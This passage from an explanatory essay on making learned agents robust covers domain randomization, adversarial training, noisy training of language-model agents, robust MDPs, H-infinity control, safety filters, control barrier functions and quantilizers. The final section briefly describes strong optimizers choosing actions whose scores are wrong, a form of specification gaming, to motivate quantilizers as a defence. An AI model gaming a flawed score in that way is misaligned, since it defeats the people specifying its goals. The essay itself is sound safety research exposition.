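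By 2026, similar methods worked with far less equipment. *AdaptManip* (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to lift and deliver boxes. During training, the simulator varied the robot's mass, the floor's friction, the strength of the joint controllers, outside disturbances, and the box's size, mass and balance. Training each of two policies took about a day on a single graphics processor, whereas OpenAI had used 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines for the cube. The trained system was then deployed on the real robot without further tuning.

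Training in randomized simulations is harder to apply to soft objects. He and Xu describe a 2018 system that was trained this way to handle cloth. The real robot succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest task, but only about 40% on diagonal folding and 47% on hanging. They conclude that perception and broad movements transferred but the behaviour of the material did not, and that randomizing more heavily has done the least to narrow this gap. This is probably because randomization changes the numbers in a simulator's equations but not the equations themselves. If no setting makes simulated cloth fold like real cloth, a wider range of settings won't include the right one.

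### Training against an opponent

Random draws may rarely produce the combination of conditions that defeats a policy. Adversarial training uses a second learner, the adversary, to look for it. In the version that Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, study, the adversary adds a disturbance ā to each of the agent's actions a. The agent's policy π and the adversary's policy ν then solve

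max over π, min over ν: E [ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ + αāₜ) ],

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and α limits the strength of the disturbance. In the experiments, each component of the agent's action could range from −1 to 1 and each component of the disturbance from −0.25 to 0.25.

If the agent and the adversary both played perfectly, the agent would have a guaranteed minimum return against any disturbance within the adversary's limits. The designer would not need to list each uncertain property. However, the guarantee would not cover every change in mass or friction, because an adversary that can only disturb the agent's actions cannot reproduce all of them.

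Training usually falls short of perfect play, and an agent trained against a single adversary can learn the wrong behavior. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the adversary settles on north wind, the robot learns to always lean north and may fall when the wind stops. Adding random noise to the adversary's choice doesn't solve this, because a little noise leaves the wind predictable and a lot makes it cancel out on average. The robot still doesn't learn that a strong, steady wind could come from either side.

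Vinitsky and colleagues trained agents against adversaries in separate runs and then swapped the adversaries. An agent trained against one adversary earned a high reward against it but did very badly against those from other runs. Agents trained against three adversaries, with one picked at random for each episode, also did well against unfamiliar ones.

They then tested three simulated walking robots with unfamiliar combinations of high and low friction on different parts of the body. For comparison, they trained other agents with no disturbances, or with randomized mass and friction.

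| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

*Average reward over ten training runs in the unfamiliar conditions.*

The advantage of several adversaries was large for the one-legged Hopper, modest for Half-Cheetah and negligible for the four-legged Ant. A single adversary nearly doubled Hopper's score on these tests, but slightly lowered it, from 1,182 to 1,094, on other tests that scaled friction uniformly over the whole body. Its benefit was therefore unreliable, a serious fault in a method meant to provide robustness.

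Other methods fall between varying the environment at random and training against a full opponent. He and Xu describe EPOpt, which draws random simulators but trains only on those where the agent does worst. They think this caution helps when the working environment is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise lowers performance unnecessarily. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, uses a training system that chooses environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable result.

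### Unclear users and unreliable tools

Language-model agents have to deal with users who leave out details and software tools that return errors, much as robots have to deal with slippery floors and weak motors. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to train for both problems. Meituan, a Chinese company, trained a model with 560 billion parameters in more than 10,000 artificial environments covering over 20 subject areas. During reinforcement learning, it added noise by making some user instructions ambiguous or erratic and making some tools fail or return contradictory or partial results. Every task remained solvable, so the agent wouldn't lose reward for failing at something impossible. Meituan started with mild noise and increased it as the gap between the model's results with and without noise shrank.

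Meituan compared this training with the same kind of training without noise on two benchmarks of multi-step service tasks. VitaBench covers food delivery, in-store services and travel, and τ²-Bench covers customer support. Each has a clean and a noisy version.

| Test | Before this training | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench, clean | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench, noisy | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
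| τ²-Bench, clean | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-Bench, noisy | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

*Percentage of tasks completed, averaged over four attempts.*

Training without noise mostly improved the model's performance in clean environments. On VitaBench, it raised the clean score by 18.6 points but the noisy score by only 7. Adding noise to the training doubled the noisy gain, to 14.2 points, without lowering the clean score. Even after training with noise, the model's noisy score on τ²-Bench was 21 points below its clean score, about the same gap as before either kind of training.

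Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at Meituan, tested a similar method on two much smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Another language model made users' requests vague, inconsistent or cluttered before a task began, and altered some of the tools' replies during it. This noise affected at most half of the agent's 64 attempts at each task. The algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the average for attempts of the same kind, noisy or clean, so that an attempt didn't count as poor merely because its conditions were harder. When noise lowered the success rate by less than five percentage points, the system increased both the difficulty of the noise and the share of noisy attempts.

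On noisy tests in six areas, the smaller model beat the best of three standard training methods by 1.25 to 5.5 points, and the larger model did so by 2 to 6.5 points. On clean tests, the smaller model gained 0.5 to 2 points. After training, the smaller model averaged 11.4 tool calls on noisy shopping tasks, down from 13.9, and wrote about twice as much text. Chen and colleagues suggest that its fuller messages may have reduced the need for further calls.

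These gains are for noise that resembles the training noise. Several of the same researchers helped create the noisy benchmark, which also consists of difficult users and faulty tools. Separate tests are needed to show whether noise training helps with other kinds of change, such as tools that take different arguments.

### Can there be too much variety?

One objection to varied training is that nobody knows in advance how much variety an agent can use. If the ranges are too wide, there may be no single policy that works across them. The motor example has an exact limit. Under the rule u = −kx, a full-strength motor is stable only if k is below 11, and a motor with 80% of that strength is stable only if k is above 11.25, so no value of k works for both. Well before that limit, the controller has to recover more slowly with the correct motor to handle the others.

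Too much noise also made the language-model agents perform worse. Chen and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B with parts of their method removed and tested it on food-delivery tasks.

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Some noisy attempts, constant difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Some noisy attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50 | 22.25 |

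The model trained with noise in every attempt learned very little and did worse than the model trained without noise, even on the noisy test. This is probably because an algorithm that learns by comparing attempts needs some of them to succeed, and few did under constant noise. Mixing in attempts without noise produced most of the improvement, and raising the difficulty gradually added only a little.

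Defenders of varied training reply that these results support controlling the variety rather than abandoning it. Automatic domain randomization widens a range only after the agent succeeds at the edge of the current one, and the method of Chen and colleagues strengthens the noise only once the current level does little harm. An agent with memory can also cope with wider ranges than one without. In the motor example, a controller that starts with u = −10x and sees the distance double can infer that the motor is at 80% strength and use u = −12.5x to reach the target in one more step. Akkaya and colleagues gave their policy a memory for this reason. They argued that when there are too many environments to memorize a solution for each, training favours a policy that identifies its current environment.

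The reply is less convincing for the Half-Cheetah robot. Vinitsky and colleagues trained it with friction between 0.1 and 0.9 times the normal value, and also varied its mass. Tested over those same ranges, it scored 3,864, while a robot trained only with normal friction and mass scored 5,659. The randomized robot had learned to do well on slippery ground and did poorly elsewhere. When they changed the friction range to between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal value, domain randomization gave the most robust policy of the methods they compared.

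The second range was slightly wider than the first, so width alone was not the problem. The averaging objective cannot fully explain the failure either. The ordinary robot's policy had a higher average over the conditions in which the randomized robot trained, so a perfect learner using the randomized objective would have found that policy or a better one. Vinitsky and colleagues also attribute the failure partly to the difficulty of the optimization. A designer therefore cannot assume that a policy handles its whole training range, and has to test it at many points within the range because an average score can hide a failure in one part.

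### When practice without noise works better

A second objection challenges the assumption that an agent should train in conditions like those it will meet. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) trained some agents in a noisy game and others in the same game without noise, then tested both groups in the noisy game. In many cases the agents trained without noise did better, much as a tennis player might play better in wind after learning the strokes indoors.

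The experiments used 60 variants of simplified versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. The researchers worked out p, the probability of moving from each state of the game to each other state after each action. For the noisy variants, they replaced p with

(|S| p + δ) / (|S| + Σδ),

where |S| is the number of states, δ is a random number drawn separately for each possible move, and Σδ adds these numbers up so that the probabilities still total 1. The numbers came from a bell curve centred on zero, with a spread of 0.1 for low noise and 0.5 for high noise, and the computer drew new ones before every game. The noise made impossible moves possible, so that Pac-Man or a ghost might suddenly jump across the board. If negative probabilities count as zero, such jumps take up roughly 4% of the probability at low noise and 17% at high noise.

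The agents learned with two standard methods that keep a table of the estimated value of every action in every state. Each agent trained for 1,000 games, and the researchers averaged the results of 500 agents. On one Pac-Man board, the agents trained in the noise-free game performed better at both noise levels, with both learning methods and with two ways of exploring. Results were similar on other boards and in Pong and Breakout.

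The effect also appeared without artificial noise. In one Pac-Man variant, a ghost teleported when its randomly chosen move would have taken it into a wall, as Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Look Around!*, an earlier version of the paper. Agents trained with ordinary, randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained with the teleporting ones. Changing how the computer's paddle moved in Pong gave a similar result, by a smaller margin.

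Noise-free training did not always produce the better agent, possibly because the agents sometimes explored differently. Bono and colleagues recorded which combinations of state and action each agent tried during training. The agent trained without noise tended to do as well or better when both agents had tried nearly the same combinations, while the agent trained with noise tended to do better when they had tried different ones. The relationship was moderate in Pac-Man, with a rank correlation of 0.43, and weaker in Pong, at 0.26.

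Noise can make practice harder without adding anything to learn. An agent can't predict a random jump across the board, and the best move beforehand is often the same as it would be without jumps. But a jump can make a good move look bad, which slows learning. Friction, by contrast, stays the same throughout a run and changes which action is best. A robot that has never practised on a slippery floor may never have learned to take shorter steps. The indoor-training result is therefore a stronger argument against copying every random disturbance into training than against varying properties, such as friction, that change which action is best.

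The evidence for this result is also narrow. Bono and colleagues point out that all their experiments used Atari-style games, and they leave open whether the conclusions carry over to the neural-network methods behind most current agents. An agent that learns with a table treats every state separately, so it can't apply what it learns after one jump to a similar situation elsewhere on the board. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with large neural networks, practice without noise beat practice entirely with noise, 16.00 to 13.25 on the noisy test, but a mixture of the two beat both.

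## The case for choosing actions by their worst case

An agent trained under many conditions can still fail under some of them, as the Half-Cheetah robot did when Vinitsky and colleagues trained it with randomized friction. Researchers who favour worst-case rules don't want tolerance to depend on what an agent happened to learn. They ask the designer to state what may differ from the nominal model and by how much, and then to compute the policy whose worst average result over all those possibilities is best. If the real environment is one of them, the agent will do at least that well on average, because that result is the minimum over the whole set.

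The approach comes from robust optimization. In *Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) studied problems where the designer knows only that the data lie in an uncertainty set, and required every constraint to hold for all values in that set. A bridge designed this way has to carry every load in the set, including the unlikely ones.

### Three rules for an unknown floor

Suppose a delivery robot has to pick a speed before it knows whether the floor is dry, damp or icy. The numbers in brackets are the probabilities of the three conditions.

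| Speed | Dry (0.80) | Damp (0.15) | Icy (0.05) | Average | Worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 60 | −200 | 79 | −200 | 250 |
| Medium | 80 | 70 | 10 | 75 | 10 | 40 |
| Slow | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A robot that maximizes its average result goes fast. Maximin picks slow, because the worst result at that speed, 50, is better than the worst result at either of the others. Minimax regret compares each result with the best one available on the same floor, which is 100 on a dry floor, 70 on a damp one and 50 on an icy one. Medium falls short of these by 20, 0 and 40. Its largest regret is therefore 40, which is lower than the largest regret at either other speed, so the rule picks medium.

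Which action has the best average depends on probabilities that the designer may not know well. If the floor is icy 7% of the time and dry 78%, medium has the better average, by 73.6 to 73.0, but a hundred days of records can't reliably distinguish 7% from 5%. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) is motivated by the same problem, that estimates of transition probabilities are often far from accurate.

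Maximin avoids the problem by ignoring the probabilities. It would pick slow even if ice appeared once in a million days. Minimax regret also ignores them, but it is less cautious here because it counts the earnings lost by going slowly on a dry floor. Oddly, adding an option that minimax regret rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the robot could also use studded wheels, which earn 120 on ice and nothing on other floors. The best result on ice is now 120, so medium's largest regret rises to 110 and slow's to 70. The studded wheels have a largest regret of 100, so the rule rejects them, but it now picks slow instead of medium.

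The choice of set can matter as much as the choice of rule. If the designer leaves ice out of the set, maximin picks medium and minimax regret picks fast. A set can also contain probabilities instead of floors. Suppose the chance of a damp floor is 0.15 and the chance of ice is anywhere from 0 to 0.10. The lowest possible average is 64 for fast, 71.5 for medium and 50 for slow, so maximin picks medium. This kind of set allows for ice without treating it as certain. Robust Markov decision processes also use it.

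### Planning for a range of models

A robust Markov decision process, or robust MDP, applies maximin to a whole sequence of actions. If 𝒫 is the uncertainty set of possible dynamics, the designer looks for the policy π that solves

max over π, min over P in 𝒫: J(π, P).

One can picture an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the most damaging dynamics in the set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*, traces such problems back to 1973. The modern theory began three decades later with work by Nilim and El Ghaoui and, independently, Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002; journal version 2005). Both showed that these problems can be solved with a small change to the standard method for ordinary MDPs.

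The standard method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the end of the task. Let Vₖ(s) be the largest total that the robot can guarantee from state s with k steps left. The robust Bellman equation is

Vₖ(s) = max over a, min over P in 𝒫(s, a): Σ P(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + Vₖ₋₁(s′) ],

where 𝒫(s, a) contains the possible probabilities of the next state s′ after action a, and r is the reward. The ordinary Bellman equation is the same without the minimum.

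The can-collecting robot makes a small enough example to solve by hand. Suppose its designer knows only that β, the chance that a low battery survives a search, is between 0.75 and 0.9. With one step left, the robot can guarantee 2 on a high battery by searching and 1 on a low battery by waiting. With two steps left, the same calculation gives 3.9 and 2. The next update, for a low battery with three steps left, looks like this:

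| Action | If β = 0.9 | If β = 0.75 | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.9(2 + 2) + 0.1(−3 + 3.9) = 3.69 | 0.75(2 + 2) + 0.25(−3 + 3.9) = 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Wait | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recharge | 0 + 3.9 = 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The total is linear in β, so checking the two ends of the range is enough, and this check shows that the robot should recharge. Working backwards gives the same answer for every longer horizon, so this robot recharges whenever it has three or more steps left. A robot that assumes β = 0.9 recharges only when it has six or more left.

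For tasks with no fixed end, the designer discounts future values by γ and repeats the update until the values settle. Each repetition multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, as in an ordinary MDP.

Finding the minimum adds little computation if the sets have a convenient form. In a shorter paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". Iyengar's timings, which he called preliminary, show a larger increase. The robust and ordinary methods needed about the same number of repetitions, but the robust one took nearly twice as long on random problems with 500 states and almost five times as long on those with 2,000.

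### Why the uncertainty has to separate

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for every state and action. This is valid only if the adversary's choice of transition probabilities for one state and action doesn't restrict its choice for any other. Iyengar called this property rectangularity, following work in economics. The battery example has this property because β affects only one action in one state.

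Often a single unknown affects several states. Suppose rain makes the lobby slippery and frost makes the yard slippery, but rain and frost never occur together. With a rectangular set, the robot would still plan for both places to be slippery on the same trip.

Iyengar illustrates the problem with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and each of the other sixty is either blue or green. Someone draws a ball, says whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is one in three, however many of the balls are blue. But a rectangular set lets the adversary use a different urn at each stage. At the first stage, all sixty can be green, so the chance that the ball is not green is only one in three. At the second stage, all sixty can be blue, so the chance that a ball that isn't green is red is also only one in three. A robot planning this way would put the worst-case chance of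 red at one in nine, which is wrong for every possible urn.

Without rectangularity, however, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Grand-Clément gives a proof that converts the question of whether a route can visit every point of a network exactly once into a question of this kind. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), finding even an approximate answer is NP-hard in general. Grand-Clément also proves that, for convex sets that include their own boundaries, a robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is rectangular across states.

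Rectangularity across states has a stronger version, in which the adversary also chooses separately for each action within a state. Suppose one of two doors leads to a room full of cans and the other to an empty room, and the robot doesn't know which. Under the stronger version, the adversary can make both rooms empty, so the robot can't guarantee finding any cans. The weaker version can keep the doors linked so that one room always has cans, and the robot can then find them half the time by tossing a coin. The best policy under the weaker version may therefore have to be random, whereas the stronger version always allows a best policy without randomness.

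A robot with a memory could do better still, because after one trip it would know which door to use. Grand-Clément uses a similar example to show that the best policy may depend on the agent's history. But such learning helps only if the doors stay as they are, and Iyengar's rectangular adversary may choose again at every visit. He considers this reasonable for road traffic, where conditions may have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction, but doubtful for data networks, where returns happen too quickly for much to change. He proves that the adversary's ability to change its choice makes no difference if the policy always responds to a state in the same way.

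### The same idea in feedback control

After Doyle's counterexample, control engineers developed worst-case methods, including H-infinity control, which George Zames introduced in 1981. The engineer bounds the error in the model and looks for a controller that keeps the system stable for every error within the bound.

In the earlier motor example, x′ = 10x + bu, suppose the designer knows only that the motor's strength b is between 0.88 and 1. The designer can then write b as 0.94 + d, where d is between −0.06 and 0.06. The rule u = −10.64x cancels the growth term 10x for a motor of strength 0.94. A motor of any other strength adds an unexpected push of d times u.

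A push of 1 mm moves the system 1 mm from its target, and the controller responds with a command of size 10.64. The error in the motor's strength turns that command into a new push of at most 0.06 × 10.64, or 0.64 mm. Each trip around the loop therefore shrinks the deviation by at least 36%, so the system always recovers. In general, if the error turns a command into a push at most δ times as large, and the rest of the loop turns a push into a command at most G times as large, the system is stable whenever δG is less than 1. This is the small-gain theorem. The H-infinity norm is the largest amplification at any frequency, and the design method is used to find a controller that makes it small.

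Training on an equal mixture of the weakest and strongest motors gave almost the same rule, u = −10.6x. But the small-gain argument covers every motor in between, and even a motor whose strength changes at every step. The designer can also use it to detect when a range is too wide. For motors between 0.8 and 1, which no rule of the form u = −kx can handle, the same calculation gives a δG of about 1.11. A designer who relied on training might discover that the range was too wide only after many failed runs.

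Besides a single unknown number, the error can be a delay or a vibration that the model leaves out, as long as the engineer can bound its effect. The bound usually varies with frequency, because models tend to describe slow movements better than fast vibrations. As with rectangular sets, a simple bound may include combinations of errors that could never occur together, and the controller has to tolerate those too. Starting in 1982, Doyle and others developed methods that describe the structure of the errors more exactly.

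### When the real environment lies outside the set

The guarantee holds only if the real environment belongs to the set. Suppose the can-collecting robot's charging base breaks, so trying to recharge leaves the battery low. The designer allowed for a worn battery but not for a broken base. Because the cautious robot guards against a worn battery, it depends more on the base. It keeps trying to recharge until it has two steps left, then waits for cans and earns 2. A robot that assumes β = 0.9 gives up on the base with five steps left and starts searching. It earns about 7.9 if its battery is as good as it assumes and rescuers still bring a charged replacement when it runs flat.

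Unlike a trained policy, a worst-case rule comes with an explicit list of assumptions about how the working environment may differ from the training environment, so the designer can check them one by one. But the designer has to choose what to list, and the list will omit any difference that nobody thought of.

Where the uncertainty comes from limited data, statistics can set the size of the set. Iyengar starts with the observed frequencies and includes every set of probabilities whose relative entropy from them, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is below a threshold. Suppose engineers have logged 100 searches on a low battery, and the battery survived 90 of them. The set then contains every β for which

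β ln(β/0.9) + (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/0.1) ≤ t.

For 95% confidence, t is about 0.019, which gives a range for β from 0.84 to 0.95. With 900 survivals in 1,000 searches, the range narrows to about 0.88 to 0.92. More data can therefore lead the robot to search when it would otherwise have waited. On its last step, the robot waited when β could be as low as 0.75. If β is at least 0.84, searching gives an average reward of at least about 1.2, compared with 1 for waiting, so the robot searches.

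The guarantee now holds only with some probability. According to Grand-Clément's notes, the policy achieves its guaranteed return at least as often as the set contains the true dynamics. The set must contain the true dynamics for every state and action at once, so a 95% range for each does not give 95% confidence in all of them. With 100 independent 95% ranges, the chance that all are right is 0.6%, so a designer who wants a strong overall guarantee has to widen each range.

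Statistical ranges also cover only the error from having too little data. If the data come from a simulator, a million runs will narrow the range almost to a point around the simulator's β, but the real battery's β may be far from that point. The designer then needs data from the working environment or a separate allowance for the reality gap.

### When the set is too large

A designer who worries about leaving something out may make the set so large that the agent becomes too cautious. Suppose the delivery robot can also stay in its dock for a reward of 0, and the designer adds a flooded floor on which moving at any speed destroys the robot, for a reward of −300. Maximin now keeps the robot in its dock forever. Minimax regret does the same, because moving on a flooded floor is 300 worse than staying put, while staying put is never more than 100 worse than the best action. The robot is then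 useless, even if it would never be sent out in a flood.

*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for agents that train against an adversary. In its example, the adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets, one of which is locked, and the robot is penalized if it tries to fetch the bowl and fails. If the adversary is allowed to use the locked cabinet, it will, and the robot does not learn to try reliably, even though the bowl is always reachable in the real environment.

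The proposed remedy is to limit the set to feasible environments, those in which some policy could achieve at least a chosen return λ. During training, the adversary receives a large penalty for choosing any other environment. In the floor example, any positive λ up to 50 removes the flood, where the best possible return is 0, and keeps the ice, where it is 50, so slow is again the maximin choice.

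Lanier and colleagues tested this in a grid world and three simulated control tasks where the adversary could create impossible conditions. Their agents had better worst-case results on the feasible tasks than agents trained with ordinary maximin, domain randomization or a regret objective. They chose tasks whose feasible set they could calculate exactly, so that they could check the results. In a complex simulator, the adversary would have to estimate which environments are feasible, and someone would still have to choose λ. Setting λ too high removes hard conditions that the agent will meet.

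Another way to trim the set is to rule out implausible events. A common kind of set assumes that, with some probability R, the next state may be any state at all. Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, object that a gust of wind can push a drone to a nearby position but not to the far side of the map. They allow only states that the nominal model could reach in one step from the current state. The worst-case value of the next state is then

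(1 − R) × (average value under the nominal model) + R × (lowest value among the reachable states).

Suppose R is 0.1, the average value is 50, the worst state anywhere is worth −200 and the worst reachable state is worth 20. The usual set, which includes every state, gives a value of 25, while the trimmed set, which includes only reachable states, gives 47. In Hwang and Hong's experiments, agents trained with the trimmed set earned more reward in altered environments than both standard agents and earlier robust ones. However, the trimming relies on the nominal model, so the agent has no protection against a move that the simulator wrongly excludes.

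### Softer pessimism

A designer can also choose a rule somewhere between the average and the worst case. Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning*, do this by replacing the average value of the next state with an expectile, a kind of average that gives bad outcomes extra weight. The α-expectile of an uncertain result X is the number m for which

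α × E[amount by which X exceeds m] = (1 − α) × E[amount by which X falls short of m].

When α is 0.5, m is the ordinary average. When α is 0.25, shortfalls count three times as much as gains, and as α approaches 0, m approaches the worst possible result. Applied to the delivery robot's three speeds, the expectiles are:

| α | Fast | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 79 | 75 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 53.6 | 69.1 | 50 |
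| 0.05 | −53.2 | 44.2 | 50 |

The robot goes fast if α is above about 0.43, slow if it is below about 0.07, and medium in between. This is still a worst-case rule, but over a limited set of floor probabilities. For α = 0.25, the set contains every reweighting of the three floors in which the factor multiplying one floor's probability is at most three times the factor multiplying any other's. For both fast and medium, the worst reweighting raises the chance of ice from 5% to about 14%. An expectile can't protect against a floor to which the nominal model gives zero probability, because reweighting leaves that probability at zero.

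Most reinforcement learning algorithms need only a small change to use expectiles. Clavier and colleagues found that this change made agents more robust than standard training did. Combined with domain randomization, it performed nearly as well as the best robust methods with less computation. They also describe a version that adjusts α automatically during training.

### Guarantees for small problems, approximations for large ones

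Exact worst-case planning needs a value for every state, and the number of states grows very quickly as variables are added. A robot arm with ten joints, each in one of ten positions, has ten billion states. Iyengar limited his method to problems that ordinary dynamic programming can solve. Even with rectangular sets, *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states that a single robust Bellman update can take too much computation to be practical.

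Theorists have made progress on the exact problem. In *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied sets that limit the error in each transition probability separately. They proved that, with a fixed discount factor, the number of arithmetic steps in a robust planning method grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however many digits the probabilities have. Iyengar had advised against such sets because he saw no statistical basis for choosing their size. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats a broader class, in which linear constraints can link uncertainty about a reward to uncertainty about the next state. But a method whose running time is polynomial in the number of states still needs a lot of computation when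 there are ten billion states.

For large or continuous problems, researchers replace the table of values with a neural network and estimate the minimum from experience. Hwang and Hong train a second, pessimistic agent alongside the main one to estimate the worst reachable outcome, which lets them use standard deep learning algorithms. They prove that the table version converges, but support the neural-network version with experiments. Clavier and colleagues describe a similar divide in the wider field, where methods that train against varied or hostile environments work well on realistic benchmarks but tend to rely on heuristics.

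The one-line proof still applies to any policy such a method produces, but only if someone can calculate that policy's true minimum over the set. If a network overestimates that minimum, the guarantee is false. The agents that Vinitsky and colleagues trained against a single adversary had this problem.

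## The case for limiting what an agent may do in unfamiliar conditions

Exact worst-case planning is impractical for large problems, so some engineers accept that the learned policy may be fragile, as long as a simpler rule limits the harm the policy can do when conditions change.

The main attraction of limiting what an agent may do is that the limits can be simple. A learned policy may have billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can check its response to every input. A rule like "never go faster than you can stop" is short enough to analyse completely, and developers can retrain the policy without analysing the rule again.

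### Checking each action before the agent takes it

In robotics, such a rule usually takes the form of a safety filter, a separate component that checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention mechanism. Suppose the can-collecting robot is back in the office with the stairwell, and its designer has added a filter with a map of the stairs. Each step then goes as follows:

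1. The learned policy proposes an action, such as driving forward at full speed.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would leave the robot, and calculates how much room would remain if the robot then braked to a halt.
3. If some room would remain, the robot carries out the action.
4. If not, the intervention mechanism substitutes the fallback policy's action, which is to brake now.

If the robot starts in a position from which braking would keep it off the stairs, the filter keeps it off them whatever the learned policy proposes. The filter allows an action only if braking would still work afterwards. When it refuses an action, the robot brakes, and the previous check has already established that braking will work. The robot therefore never reaches a position from which it can't stop in time.

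*Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out that this reasoning holds for any fallback, as long as the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will succeed. A poor fallback makes the robot less useful but no less safe. With weak brakes, the robot has to start braking further from the stairs, so the filter intervenes more often.

A safety filter can blend the policy's command with a fallback instead of switching abruptly between them. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), the base filter monitors the same stopping margin and, when it falls below a threshold, mixes the policy's command with a braking command in a fixed ratio. Constrained decoding applies a related idea more narrowly to language-model agents, by blocking malformed tool calls as the model writes them.

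Aerospace engineers call this arrangement run time assurance, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs and Feron, 2021) introduces it as a family of safety filters. One example is Auto GCAS, an automatic collision avoidance system that entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its designers made it wait until nearly the last moment so that it wouldn't interfere with pilots who were flying low on purpose. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived until the system began a recovery. *Aviation Week* published the cockpit footage that year.

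### Staying inside a safe region

A filter that checks only whether the robot can still stop will let it race towards the stairs and then brake hard. A control barrier function slows it down gradually instead. Let h(x) be the safety margin in state x, positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The barrier condition limits how much of the margin the robot may use up in one step:

h(x′) ≥ (1 − c) h(x), where c is between 0 and 1.

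In continuous time the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −c h, where c is any positive constant. In both versions, the speed at which the robot is allowed to approach the edge falls as it gets closer.

Suppose the robot's distance from the stairs, h, is 2 m and c is 0.2. The policy proposes moving 0.8 m forward. The condition allows at most c times h, or 0.4 m, so the filter substitutes 0.4 m, the permitted action closest to the proposal. The next step can be at most 0.32 m, and the one after that about 0.26 m. Even if the robot takes the largest permitted step each time, it is still 0.21 m from the stairs after ten steps and never reaches them. If c were 0, the robot could never get closer to the stairs than it already was. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) criticizes earlier conditions of that kind as too restrictive inside the safe region.

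*Control Barrier Functions* (2019) warns that noise and modelling errors might force a system out of its safe set. Suppose a sloping floor makes the robot slip an extra 5 cm towards the stairs at every step, and the filter's model leaves this out. If the policy keeps pushing forward, the robot goes over the edge on the tenth step. A designer who knows that the slip never exceeds 5 cm per step can measure h from a line 25 cm before the edge. The robot may slip past the line, but then h is negative and the condition requires it to reverse by at least a fifth of the overshoot. At the edge, 25 cm past the line, that means reversing at least 5 cm, which is enough to cancel the slip. The guarantee therefore needs a bound on the model's error, just as worst-case planning does.

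### Optimizing less hard

Quantilizers are meant to limit harm that nobody has described. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed them in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring action tends to find actions whose scores are wrong. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, D, such as the choices people make in the same job, and ranks those actions by score. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative frequencies the actions have in D.

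This bounds the harm. The top fraction has a total probability of q under D, so the quantilizer divides the probability of each action in it by q to make them add up to 1. Every other action gets probability zero. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows, no action a can then have a probability Q(a) greater than D(a)/q, even when q cuts through a group of equally frequent actions. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

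Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent simply drew its actions from D.

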